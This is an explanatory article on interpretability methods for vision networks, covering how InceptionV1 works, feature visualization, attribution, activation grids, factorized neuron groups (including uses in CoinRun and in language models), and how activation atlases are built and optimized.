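# Activation atlases and other views of what whole layers of a vision network represent

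## Background: InceptionV1 and pictures of single neurons

An activation atlas is a map of what one layer of an image-recognition network represents. Each cell holds a small synthetic picture that stands for a pattern of activity that many photographs produce in that layer. Activation atlases date from 2019 and belong to a family of methods, the earliest from 2018, that depict many artificial neurons together. Researchers developed these methods mainly on one image classifier, InceptionV1. Most earlier work had drawn one picture per neuron.

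### How InceptionV1 turns an image into numbers

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples. A neuron is one unit in the chain that takes a weighted sum of numbers from the step before and outputs a single number, its activation. In InceptionV1, a negative sum becomes zero, so every activation is zero or positive, and a large one means the neuron fires strongly.

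InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same small detectors at every position of the image. Its first detectors each cover a patch of 7 by 7 pixels and move across a 224-by-224 image two pixels at a time. There are 64 of them, so the output is a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. The next layer processes that output as if it were an image, and so on up the network.

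Every layer produces a block of numbers with three axes, two for position and one for the detector. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article on ways to display the inside of a network, shows this block as a cube and explains how to slice it. One cell is the activation of one neuron at one position. A flat sheet is a channel, meaning one detector at all positions. A column is a spatial activation, the list of all channels' activations at one position. Because the neurons in a sheet share their weights, people often say "neuron" when they mean the channel, and a "picture of a neuron" is usually a picture of a channel.

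*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet. Its main part is a sequence of nine modules. Each module runs detectors of three sizes and a pooling step side by side, then stacks the results into one cube. The pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. In mixed4c, for instance, 128 channels come from the smallest detectors, 256 from the middle size, 64 from the largest and 64 from the pooling branch. Further pooling between some modules halves the grid, so later layers have fewer positions, and each position depends on more of the image.

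| Layer | Positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

That makes 5,488 channels and about 1.2 million activations for a single image. After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its 49 positions and takes weighted sums of the 1,024 averages to produce 1,000 logits, one score for each class. A last step turns the logits into probabilities.

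The classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and some are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Szegedy and colleagues trained on about 1.2 million images and won the 2014 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, the share of test images for which the right class was missing from the five best guesses. They achieved this by combining the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. A single network with one crop had an error of 10.07%, and this setup is closer to what interpretability researchers study.

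### Drawing a picture of one neuron

Feature visualization uses optimization to make an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) worked out the method later reused for the activation atlas. The method starts with an image of random noise. The program runs the image through the network, reads off the activation of the chosen channel, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which changing each pixel would alter the activation. It then nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation and repeats the process with the new image. The published pictures took 2,560 such steps.

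The target can also be a single neuron at one position, or a class. For classes, optimizing the logit gave better pictures than optimizing the probability. One likely reason is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to reduce the evidence for all the other classes, so the image shows little of the class itself.

Plain optimization of this kind fails because it fills the image with fine, meaningless texture that still activates the channel strongly. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand why this happens, though they traced part of the problem to pooling and to detectors that skip pixels, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Their main remedy was to disturb the image before every optimization step, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, resizing it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. Texture that works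 only when each pixel is in exactly the right place then loses its effect, while an eye or a curved edge still activates the channel. They also optimized the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which reduces the noise further.

A simpler approach is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate the channel most, but those photographs also share features by coincidence. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, the channel might be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Optimization might separate the two because it produces only what raises the activation.

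Optimizing a picture to excite a channel also has a weakness, because it yields one extreme example. For channel 143 of mixed4a, the single optimized picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues made several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, some had no eyes, and the channel seemed better described as detecting fur texture. One of the photographs that excited it showed a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur.

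### Attribution, and what t-SNE and UMAP are for

Feature visualization leaves open what an activation does to the network's answer. Attribution is an estimate of that. Write h for the spatial activation at one position of one layer. Its attribution to class c is

attribution = h · ∇ₕ logit(c)

The second term is the gradient of the logit. Each channel has one entry, the rate at which the logit would rise if that channel fired more strongly at that position. The dot product multiplies each activation by its entry and adds up the results. In a toy layer with two channels, activations of 3 and 2 and gradient entries of 0.5 and −0.25 give 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so this position adds roughly 1 to the logit of class c. A negative total would count as evidence against the class.

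The formula treats the rest of the network as linear. This is exact at mixed5b, because only an average and a weighted sum lie between that layer and the logits. At earlier layers it is an approximation, and the result also depends on the rest of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the method for its simplicity and says that no existing approach to attribution was clearly right.

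The other recurring tools are t-SNE and UMAP. A spatial activation in mixed4c is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space, so we can't view a collection of them directly. Both algorithms lay the points out in two dimensions and are designed to keep near neighbors together, so that similar activations land in the same region. A flat map can't preserve all the original distances, so it shows which activations are similar more reliably than it shows how far apart the others are.

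### Whether neurons are the right unit

By the end of 2017, Olah and colleagues had published a picture of every channel in InceptionV1 as an appendix. These pictures were not enough to understand the network, because neurons act together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares a catalog of single neurons to the alphabet. The 26 letters are the basis of written English, but the common words give a far better idea of what people can express.

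Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several different things. Channel 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A single picture of such a neuron will show either one of the things it responds to or a blend of several.

A deeper doubt was whether single neurons are special at all. If each neuron in a layer is an axis of a space, then any mixture of neurons is also a direction in that space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether the axes are special, using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. They found that the images that most excited a given neuron looked no more coherent than the images that scored highest along a random direction. A random direction might pick out digits with a certain loop or stroke, just as a neuron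 did. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, and that the neurons' axes are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

The evidence for this was a few rows of images that the researchers judged by eye. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead counted the concepts that neurons detect. They assembled images in which people had outlined about 1,200 concepts, spanning objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how far these overlapped with the outlined regions for each concept. They counted the neuron as a detector of a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. Then they randomly rotated the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. A matching correction in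 the next layer keeps the network's answers exactly the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both of the networks whose axes were rotated.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. For almost any direction, the few top-scoring images can look alike, whereas Bau's team required a response to line up with the right part of the image over a whole dataset. Their count gives a neuron no credit for a concept that nobody had outlined, but it is a much stronger test, and it is strong evidence against the claim that neurons are no better than random directions. After looking at many examples, Olah and colleagues also concluded that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons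 do.

A plausible mechanism is the step that turns negative sums into zero. It acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' axes from all other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) swapped in activation functions that single out a different set of directions, and after training the activations clustered around those directions instead.

Learned directions seem to be easier to interpret than single neurons, which are themselves easier to interpret than random directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped the activations of an early layer of ResNet50, another convolutional network, into clusters and treated each cluster's center as a direction. The top images along these directions resembled each other more than the top images of single neurons did. They measured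 similarity with an automatic score that matched human judgments reasonably well only in early layers, so they did not compare deeper layers.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether 481 people found single neurons or learned directions easier to interpret. The directions came from matrix factorization, a technique that finds sets of neurons that tend to fire together. For each neuron or direction, participants saw nine photographs that strongly excited it and nine that did not, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine. (The task came from an earlier experiment on InceptionV1, in which photographs had helped people more than feature visualizations.) Guessing would give 50%. On ResNet50, people chose correctly 85.1% of the time for the learned directions and 76.2% for neurons; on VGG16, an older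 network, they did so 81.5% and 77.1% of the time. These results come from versions of the experiment in which the contrasting photographs showed similar kinds of objects, so that people could not just sort dogs from fish, though Colin and colleagues concede that this control worked only in part. The learned directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no reliable trend.

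Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more patterns than it has neurons, so patterns must share neurons and many neurons become polysemantic. There is still evidence for studying single neurons, however. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that in language models, the neurons in one common type of layer are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn a large dictionary of directions. In tests on vision networks so far, neurons have done much better than random directions but worse than learned ones.

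In 2017, none of this helped much in choosing which combinations to draw. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". One approach is to draw the combinations of activations that real images produce.

### Forerunners

Parts of this idea were already several years old. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran a photograph through a network, kept only the activations at one layer and tried to recover the photograph from them. Starting from noise, their program looked for an image x that minimizes

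‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here Φ₀ is the saved list of activations, Φ(x) is the list that the new image produces, and R(x) is a penalty, with weight λ, on images that look unnatural, for example because neighboring pixels differ too sharply. This method is called feature inversion, and the atlas uses a version of it to draw its cells.

In a close copy of AlexNet, several layers retained enough information for a photographically accurate reconstruction, while deeper layers discarded more. From the 1,000 numbers just before the probabilities, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed five different images that were practically equivalent to the network. The differences between these images show which details the network no longer distinguished. But each reconstruction starts from one photograph, so a reader who wanted an overview of a layer would have had to look through thousands of them in no particular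 order.

Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* gives an overview of thousands of images. He ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through a network, took the 4,096 activations of a late layer for each, and used t-SNE to arrange the photographs on a plane so that images with similar activations sit side by side. In one version of the map, bright red seams mark neighbors that are far apart in the original activation space. The map displays the photographs themselves, so the viewer has to guess whether the network responded to a shape, a color or a background that two neighbors share.

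In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) combined a t-SNE map with synthetic pictures. For the neuron that stands for a class such as bell pepper, they laid out the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class with t-SNE, divided the map into ten clusters and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the center of each. They started optimization from each blurry average instead of random noise. For the bell pepper neuron, this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, of yellow peppers and of green peppers on the plant, whereas earlier methods had mixed such things in one image. The pictures for the grocery store neuron showed rows of produce and a storefront. The network classified some of the produce pictures as fig or custard apple first and grocery store second.

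The same procedure worked on neurons in the middle of the network, using the 1,000 photographs that excited each one most. Neurons in higher layers had more facets. Olah and colleagues thought the approach had "limited success" at producing variety. It also still handled one neuron at a time, which was a larger problem for anyone who wanted to see a whole layer. Ten facets for every channel in InceptionV1's nine main layers would make 54,880 pictures, and they wouldn't show which channels fire together.

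## One image seen through a whole layer: activation grids and neuron groups

A single photograph activates only some of a layer's detectors, and only in certain places. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues made use of this by drawing what InceptionV1 detected in one image, rather than cataloging everything a layer can detect. In one example, a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the network detects floppy ears.

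### Semantic dictionaries and activation grids

The spatial activation in mixed4d at one position in the photograph, such as a point on the dog's ear, is a list of 528 numbers, one for each channel. A channel's index and activation don't show what the channel detects. A semantic dictionary puts each channel's feature visualization next to its activation and sorts the list by strength. Many of the visualizations resemble things people have words for, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

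Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues kept the pictures instead of replacing them with words, because words lose detail. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different degrees of droopiness, ear length and surroundings. Labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other patterns have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

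An activation grid shows the joint effect of a layer's channels across the whole image, whereas a semantic dictionary lists the channels one by one. At each position, the program treats the spatial activation as a direction in the layer's space and optimizes a small picture that excites the layer in that direction. For mixed4d this makes 196 pictures, which the program arranges to match the positions they came from. The grids show edges in early layers and more complex shapes and parts of objects in later ones.

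The small pictures leave out how strongly the layer responded. In a toy layer with three channels, the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) point in the same direction, so they produce the same picture even though the second is twice as strong. A faint response to the background could look as important as a strong response to the dog's face. The remedy was to scale each cell's area by the magnitude of its activation vector, so that weak responses take up little space.

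The grid can also show attribution, which is usually displayed as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most for one class. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a pixel means little apart from its neighbors and is far removed from an idea like "Labrador", and that a saliency map handles only one class at a time. They instead computed the attribution of every position in a hidden layer to all 1,000 classes, then compressed those 1,000 numbers into a few that a single map could show. A reader who points at a cell sees which classes it supports most. The same calculation works between two hidden layers. Because pooling makes the gradients noisy, the team divided the gradient among the activations in each neighborhood in proportion to their size, instead of passing it all to the largest, and canceled the checkerboard patterns.

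### What each way of slicing loses

Both tools require choosing how to slice the cube of activations. The grid slices it by position, so it shows that something at the dog's ear supported "Labrador retriever" but not which of the 528 detectors did so. Slicing by channel can show that a floppy-ear detector raised the Labrador logit, but not where in the image, because it adds up the detector's effect over all positions. Working with single neurons preserves both the detector and the location, but leaves far too many units to look at.

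| Unit in mixed4d | Number of units | What a reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron (one channel at one position) | 103,488 | Nothing, but nobody can read them all |
| Position | 196 | Which detectors fired there |
| Channel | 528 | Where the detector fired |

Even for one photograph, 528 channels are a lot to inspect. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated that a person would need hours to check the many channels that each affect the answer slightly. Much of that work would be repetitive, because many channels and positions rise and fall together while others hardly respond. The team therefore looked for a way to treat the ones that act together as one unit.

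### Neuron groups

The method they chose starts by flattening the cube into a matrix with one row per position and one column per channel. For mixed4d this matrix, A, has 196 rows and 528 columns. Matrix factorization then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ W G

Each row of G is a neuron group and lists every channel's share in that group. Each row of W gives the strength of every group at one position. The user chooses the number of groups, and the program adjusts W and G to minimize the sum of the squared differences between A and W G. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) adds the condition that no entry of W or G is negative.

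Take a toy image with three positions and a layer with three channels, which we can imagine as detectors for floppy ears, fur and grass. Two groups reproduce it exactly:

```
(2  1  0)     (1  0)
(4  2  0)  =  (2  0)  ×  (2  1  0)
(0  0  3)     (0  1)     (0  0  3)
```

The group (2, 1, 0) combines ears and fur in a ratio of two to one. It has weight 1 at the top position and weight 2 at the middle one. The group (0, 0, 3) is grass alone and appears only at the bottom position. So the program separates "dog" from "grass" and maps where each occurs, although it was given neither category in advance.

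Without the condition on signs, the groups (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) would work just as well. Half of each adds up to (2, 1, 0), one of each makes (4, 2, 0), and half of the first minus half of the second leaves (0, 0, 3). But both groups mix the dog with the grass, so a reader would have to cancel one against the other to separate them. NMF rules this out because it only lets groups add to each other. This suits InceptionV1, whose activations are never negative. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged that the constraint makes groups less efficient at representing the activations. They reported that the groups seemed more independent and more meaningful in their experience, but did not measure this.

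Real activations do not factor exactly, so the factorization loses some detail. With six groups, W and G replace mixed4d's 103,488 activation values with 4,344 numbers. The reader sees only six heatmaps, made from the columns of W, and six feature visualizations, each optimized for the mixture of channels in one row of G.

Each group also has an attribution, the sum of its activations' attributions. When the mixed4d activations for a photograph of a dog and a cat are divided into six groups, two of them each raise the Labrador retriever logit by about 3.75 and lower the tiger cat logit by 0.5 or less. Another group lowers both, by 1.2 for the Labrador and 2.0 for the tiger cat. A heatmap for one class could show where the evidence for "Labrador" lies. The groups also separate evidence that distinguishes the two animals from evidence against both.

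The matrix A can hold gradients or attributions instead of activations. Factoring activations gives groups that describe what the network detected. Factoring gradients would favor groups that could change the network's answer, and factoring attributions would favor groups that produced its current answer. A factorization could also combine these three goals.

To follow how the network builds an answer, a reader also needs groups in several layers, but factoring each layer separately may produce groups that don't fit together. An early layer might have one group for fur, while a later layer has one group for the dog's head and another for its body. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues tried to make the early groups "compatible", meaning that they would combine naturally into the later ones. If the later layer has N groups, the program estimates the attribution of each earlier activation to each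 group, then splits the activation into N parts in proportion to the absolute values of those attributions. An activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two groups would become 4 and 2. The program factors the wider matrix that results from this splitting, then merges the copies of each channel. A fur channel that contributes to the head in one place and the body in another therefore tends to be split between two groups.

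The team was not confident that this procedure was the best way to formalize compatibility and expected that something better might replace it. One weakness is that the absolute value discards the sign, so an activation that suppresses a later group counts the same as one that supports it.

A more serious limit is that each set of groups is made for one photograph. The toy group that combines ears and fur fits the dog but would fit a cat badly, since a cat has fur but no floppy ears. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that reusing the groups on another image would not be effective and that each image needs its own set. A reader therefore can't compare two photographs group by group, or learn what the whole layer represents, however many photographs they examine. Activation atlases address this gap.

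### Whether the pictures can be trusted

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues called their displays speculative and raised two worries about them. The first was that a neuron's meaning might change from image to image, or that its feature visualization might misrepresent that meaning. Either problem would make a semantic dictionary misleading, because it uses the same picture for a channel every time. In response, they pointed to the earlier work on feature visualization. They had made the pictures without a second network trained to produce realistic images, so whatever appears in a picture is there because it made the neuron fire. They had also checked the neurons against photographs and more varied sets of pictures. Many neurons had a consistent meaning, but some were polysemantic. For those, they suggested showing several pictures per neuron or choosing different directions as the units.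 They also argued that an imperfect detector can still be useful to know about, and that its mistakes can be interesting.

They also worried about attribution, because research at the time had found many attribution methods unreliable. Part of the problem is that inputs can interact. Suppose an output is x times y, and both rise from 0 to 1. If x rises first, the output doesn't change until y rises, so y gets all the credit, and the reverse happens if y rises first. The method in the article, activation times gradient, gives each of them a credit of 1, although the output rose by only 1 in total. The team argued that the relationship between neighboring layers is simple and close to linear, so attribution between them is well founded. For layers further apart, they said only that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution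 to the input pixels.

These answers make the displays a reasonable source of hypotheses but do not establish that a group does what its picture and attribution suggest. Removing a group from the network and seeing what changes tests this directly, and the test is more informative if the group means the same thing in every image.

### Groups shared across many images

The simplest way to get such groups is to stack the matrices of many images on top of each other before factoring them. All the images then share one G, and only the weights differ. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this for a network that had learned by trial and reward to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin. For each frame, the network outputs an action and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the probability of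 reaching the coin. The team passed a few thousand frames through the network and made a matrix with one row for every position in every frame.

"Understanding RL Vision" found that factoring attributions to the value function worked better than factoring activations, because attribution reflects whether a response matters as well as what caused it. Attributions can be negative, so the paper puts the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Four groups from the third of the network's five convolutional layers corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character itself or enemies moving right. Each group was close to a single channel in this network, so the factorization mainly picked out the channels that mattered.

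Beyond this network's first layer, optimized pictures showed only featureless clouds of color, whatever the team tried, so they illustrated each group with the patches of real frames that excited it most. These labels helped them explain some of the network's mistakes. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background excited the coin group. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw.

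Then Hilton and colleagues tested the groups by removing them. If v is a group's list of channel shares, multiplying an activation vector by

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

deletes the part of the vector that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They built this step into the weights of the next layer, which made the network partly blind to that group, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels it failed, by cause.

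| Version of the network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw group | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy group | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures rose sharply for the targeted object and hardly at all for most others. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise for those moving right.) This is much better evidence than a plausible picture. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network could still detect many buzzsaws by means that the neuron groups had not shown. Repeating the edit never removed more than about half of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

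The groups also made more sense when the network had trained on more varied levels. Two researchers judged, on average, 20% of the groups interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, and Hilton and colleagues called their explanation, that varied training data lead to interpretable features, highly unproven. They also noticed that in unusual frames much of the attribution fell outside all the groups. Rare events have little influence on a factorization of thousands of ordinary frames, so groups shared across images may miss a network's strangest behavior.

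In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied shared groups to photographs. They collected the images that a network assigned to one class, including those it misclassified, and cut them into crops. For each crop they averaged every channel over all positions, which gave one row per crop. They then factored the resulting matrix to get the groups, which they called a concept bank. For "chain saw", the concepts in a version of ResNet50 seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The bank stays fixed, so new photographs don't need new groups, at least within a class. The program only has to find the non-negative weights that best reproduce each image's activations.

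Fel's team also measured a group's effect differently. They multiplied the weights of all the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilt the activations, and ran the rest of the network on them. A concept's importance is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. Unlike activation times gradient, this measure accounts for interactions between concepts. When a concept remained hard to understand, they took the 10% of crops in which it was strongest and factored their activations at an earlier layer, where the network had not yet merged the concept's parts.

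In one example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heatmap showed where the network had responded but not what it had responded to. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. Participants studied images along with a network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so 1 means no benefit. On huskies and wolves, where the network had learned a biased rule, the concepts scored 1.53, meaning people predicted 94% of answers correctly instead of 62%. The best of six heatmap methods scored 1.34. On fossil leaves the concepts and the best heatmap scored almost the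 same, 1.15 and 1.13. On two similar species of fox the concepts scored 0.87, so people predicted less accurately with the explanation than without it, and no other method helped either. The concepts were most useful when the network relied on something simple that people had not thought to look for, and did not help with the kind of fine distinction that makes ImageNet difficult.

The finer concepts from earlier layers were somewhat easier to recognize than the original ones. In a test, 37 people without expertise looked at five crops and tried to pick the one that came from a different concept. They were right 67% of the time for the finer concepts and 61% for the original ones, compared with 20% for guessing. Among 36 experts, the improvement was about as large but not statistically significant.

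### Groups of neurons in language models

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) described matrix factorization as common for vision networks but reported no use of it on language models. It also noted that choosing the number of groups is difficult. *COCKATIEL* (2023) applied nearly the same method as CRAFT to text classifiers, using excerpts of text instead of crops. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) then applied factorization to the neurons inside general language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

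They worked on the MLP layers, which process the representation of each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Neurons in these layers can have negative activations, which ordinary NMF cannot handle, so they used semi-non-negative factorization, which allows negative numbers in the groups but not in the weights. A group can therefore include some neurons with positive activations and others with negative ones, but groups are still only added together, never subtracted. They also kept only the largest 1% of entries in each group and set the rest to zero, so that each group contains few neurons. The data came from only 200 sentences, which another language model had written to illustrate 20 concepts.

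Shafran and colleagues compared 100 of these groups per layer with features from sparse autoencoders. They amplified each group or feature while the model continued the opening "I think that", and checked whether the text moved toward the concept in its short description. They sampled eight continuations at each of seven strengths in both directions, which makes 112 texts per group or feature. Another language model rated every text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low, and the team kept the best combination of strength and direction for each group or feature.

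There were three sets of competitors:

- 100 features drawn at random from large public autoencoders, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope.
- Autoencoders with 100 features that the team trained on the same 200 sentences.
- A method with labeled data, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept.

The groups scored higher than both kinds of autoencoder at every layer tested, and they often matched or beat difference-in-means. In Llama, their average scores were 0.10, 0.27, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.31 at layers 0, 8, 16, 23 and 31. The other methods' scores appear only in a chart. In a separate test of whether a feature responds to its own concept, the groups did about as well as the public autoencoders and better than the small ones.

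The comparison is encouraging for a method that needs so few resources, but even the best layer averaged 0.45 out of a possible 2, so most groups steered the text poorly or damaged it. The comparison may also have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The small ones had little training data, and the team reports that training them was unstable despite 252 attempts with different settings. The public ones were judged on a random sample of features from a large dictionary, while the groups came from sentences about 20 clear concepts, which may be easier to describe and to steer toward. The automatic ratings seem less of a problem because they agreed well with human ratings on 50 examples (a rank correlation of 0.8).

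The most informative experiment was on the days of the week, whose groups shared a core of neurons, though each day also had some of its own. When Shafran and colleagues amplified the core in GPT-2 Large, the scores for all seven day names rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Wednesday raised the score for "Wednesday" by 2.5 and lowered the scores for the other days by 2.7 to 4.3. The separation was less clean for some days. For example, amplifying Thursday's own neurons also raised "Wednesday" a little. A catalog of single neurons would not have revealed that the same neurons help to represent all seven days while a few others distinguish between them.

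Other researchers have since used these groups to change models. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes how to erase a model's knowledge of a concept, partly by finding the concept's neuron groups in each MLP layer and editing the weights, much as Hilton's team did with the buzzsaws. It is less clear how well the grouping method scales, since Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups in their benchmarks and left thousands of groups to future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the results as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small tests, with few systematic comparisons at large scale.

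## The InceptionV1 atlas: a million activations on one map

Factorization reduces many activations to a short list of groups. Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong, Ludwig Schubert, Ian Johnson and Chris Olah, who worked at Google and OpenAI, instead kept a large sample of the activations and arranged them on a map. They described the result in March 2019 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They reasoned that nobody can take in a million activation grids one by one. An activation atlas summarizes activation vectors roughly as a histogram summarizes numbers. It is laid out like Karpathy's map of photographs, but the pictures are feature visualizations, as in an activation grid.

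### From a million photographs to one map

Carter and colleagues ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. From each image they saved the spatial activation at one random position of the layer, avoiding the edges, where the border of the image distorts the activations. For mixed4c, they kept one of the 196 positions in each image, which gave them a million lists of 512 numbers.

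UMAP then placed the million activations on a plane. The team released a notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, that builds a smaller version of the atlas and gives some details the article leaves out. It uses 100,000 activations from mixed4c and sets UMAP to compare them by angle, so two activations with the same mix of channels count as identical even if one is much stronger. It also moves the most extreme points on the finished map inward, so that a few outliers don't squeeze the rest into a small area.

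The next step is to lay a grid over the map, 20 by 20 cells in the notebook, and average the activations in each cell channel by channel. If a toy cell contains (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0), its average is (3, 2, 0). The notebook skips any cell with ten or fewer activations, so there are at most 400 averages to draw. Strong activations count for more in these averages than weak ones, although strength didn't affect where UMAP placed them.

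Finally, the program makes a picture for each average and puts it in the matching cell. In some versions of the atlas, the size of a cell shows how many activations it contains.

### Why the objective favors angle

To draw the picture for an average v, the program looks for an image that makes the layer respond in the direction of v. If h is the image's activation at one position, the usual objective is the dot product h · v. This has a drawback, because an image can get a high score by exciting the layer strongly in roughly the right direction, even if it also excites channels that have nothing to do with v. Carter's team therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle θ between h and v:

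(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) × cosⁿ θ

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As a worked example, a layer could have two channels and a target v = (1, 0), which points along the first channel alone, with n = 4.

| Activation h | Dot product | Cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| (6, 1) | 6 | 0.99 | 5.7 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

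The plain dot product is higher for (10, 10), which excites the unwanted second channel just as much as the first, while the new objective is higher for (6, 1), which is weaker but points almost exactly in the right direction. If the power n were 1, (10, 10) would still score higher, by 7.1 to 5.9.

The last row shows why the team didn't use the cosine alone. The activation (0.1, 0) points in exactly the target direction, but the network is hardly responding. In *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used the same objective on InceptionV1, also with n = 4, and kept the dot product for this reason.

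Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, reused the recipe and included a detail from the code, which treats any cosine below 0.1 as 0.1. This probably helps at the start of optimization, when the image is noise and its activation may be nearly at right angles to the target. Without the floor, the fourth power of a cosine near zero would barely change, so small changes to the image would have almost no effect on the score. With the floor, a larger dot product still raises the score a little.

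Otherwise, the method resembles the one for single neurons. The notebook's pictures are only 80 pixels wide, and each takes 512 steps.

### Whitening

Carter and colleagues also found that whitening the activation space could improve the pictures. Some channels fire much more strongly than others, and many tend to fire together, so the cloud of activations is stretched in some directions and narrow in others. Whitening rescales the space so the cloud is about equally wide in every direction.

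Suppose that channel A typically fires at 10 and channel B at 1, and ignore any correlation between them. We want a picture for the average activation (10, 2), where A is at its usual level and B is at twice its usual level. For an image that reproduces this activation exactly, the dot product is 10 × 10 + 2 × 2, so A contributes 100 and B only 4. The optimizer will therefore work almost entirely on A, even though only B is unusually active. Whitening divides each channel by its typical strength, which turns (10, 2) into (1, 2). A now contributes 1 and B contributes 4, so the picture will mainly show what B detects.

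The notebook does this for all 512 channels at once. It computes the matrix C of average products between every pair of channels and replaces the target v with C⁻¹v, which also corrects for channels that activate together.

Carter and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand why whitening helps. The toy example suggests that it may help by keeping the same few strong channels from dominating the pictures in many cells, which makes the differences between cells easier to see.

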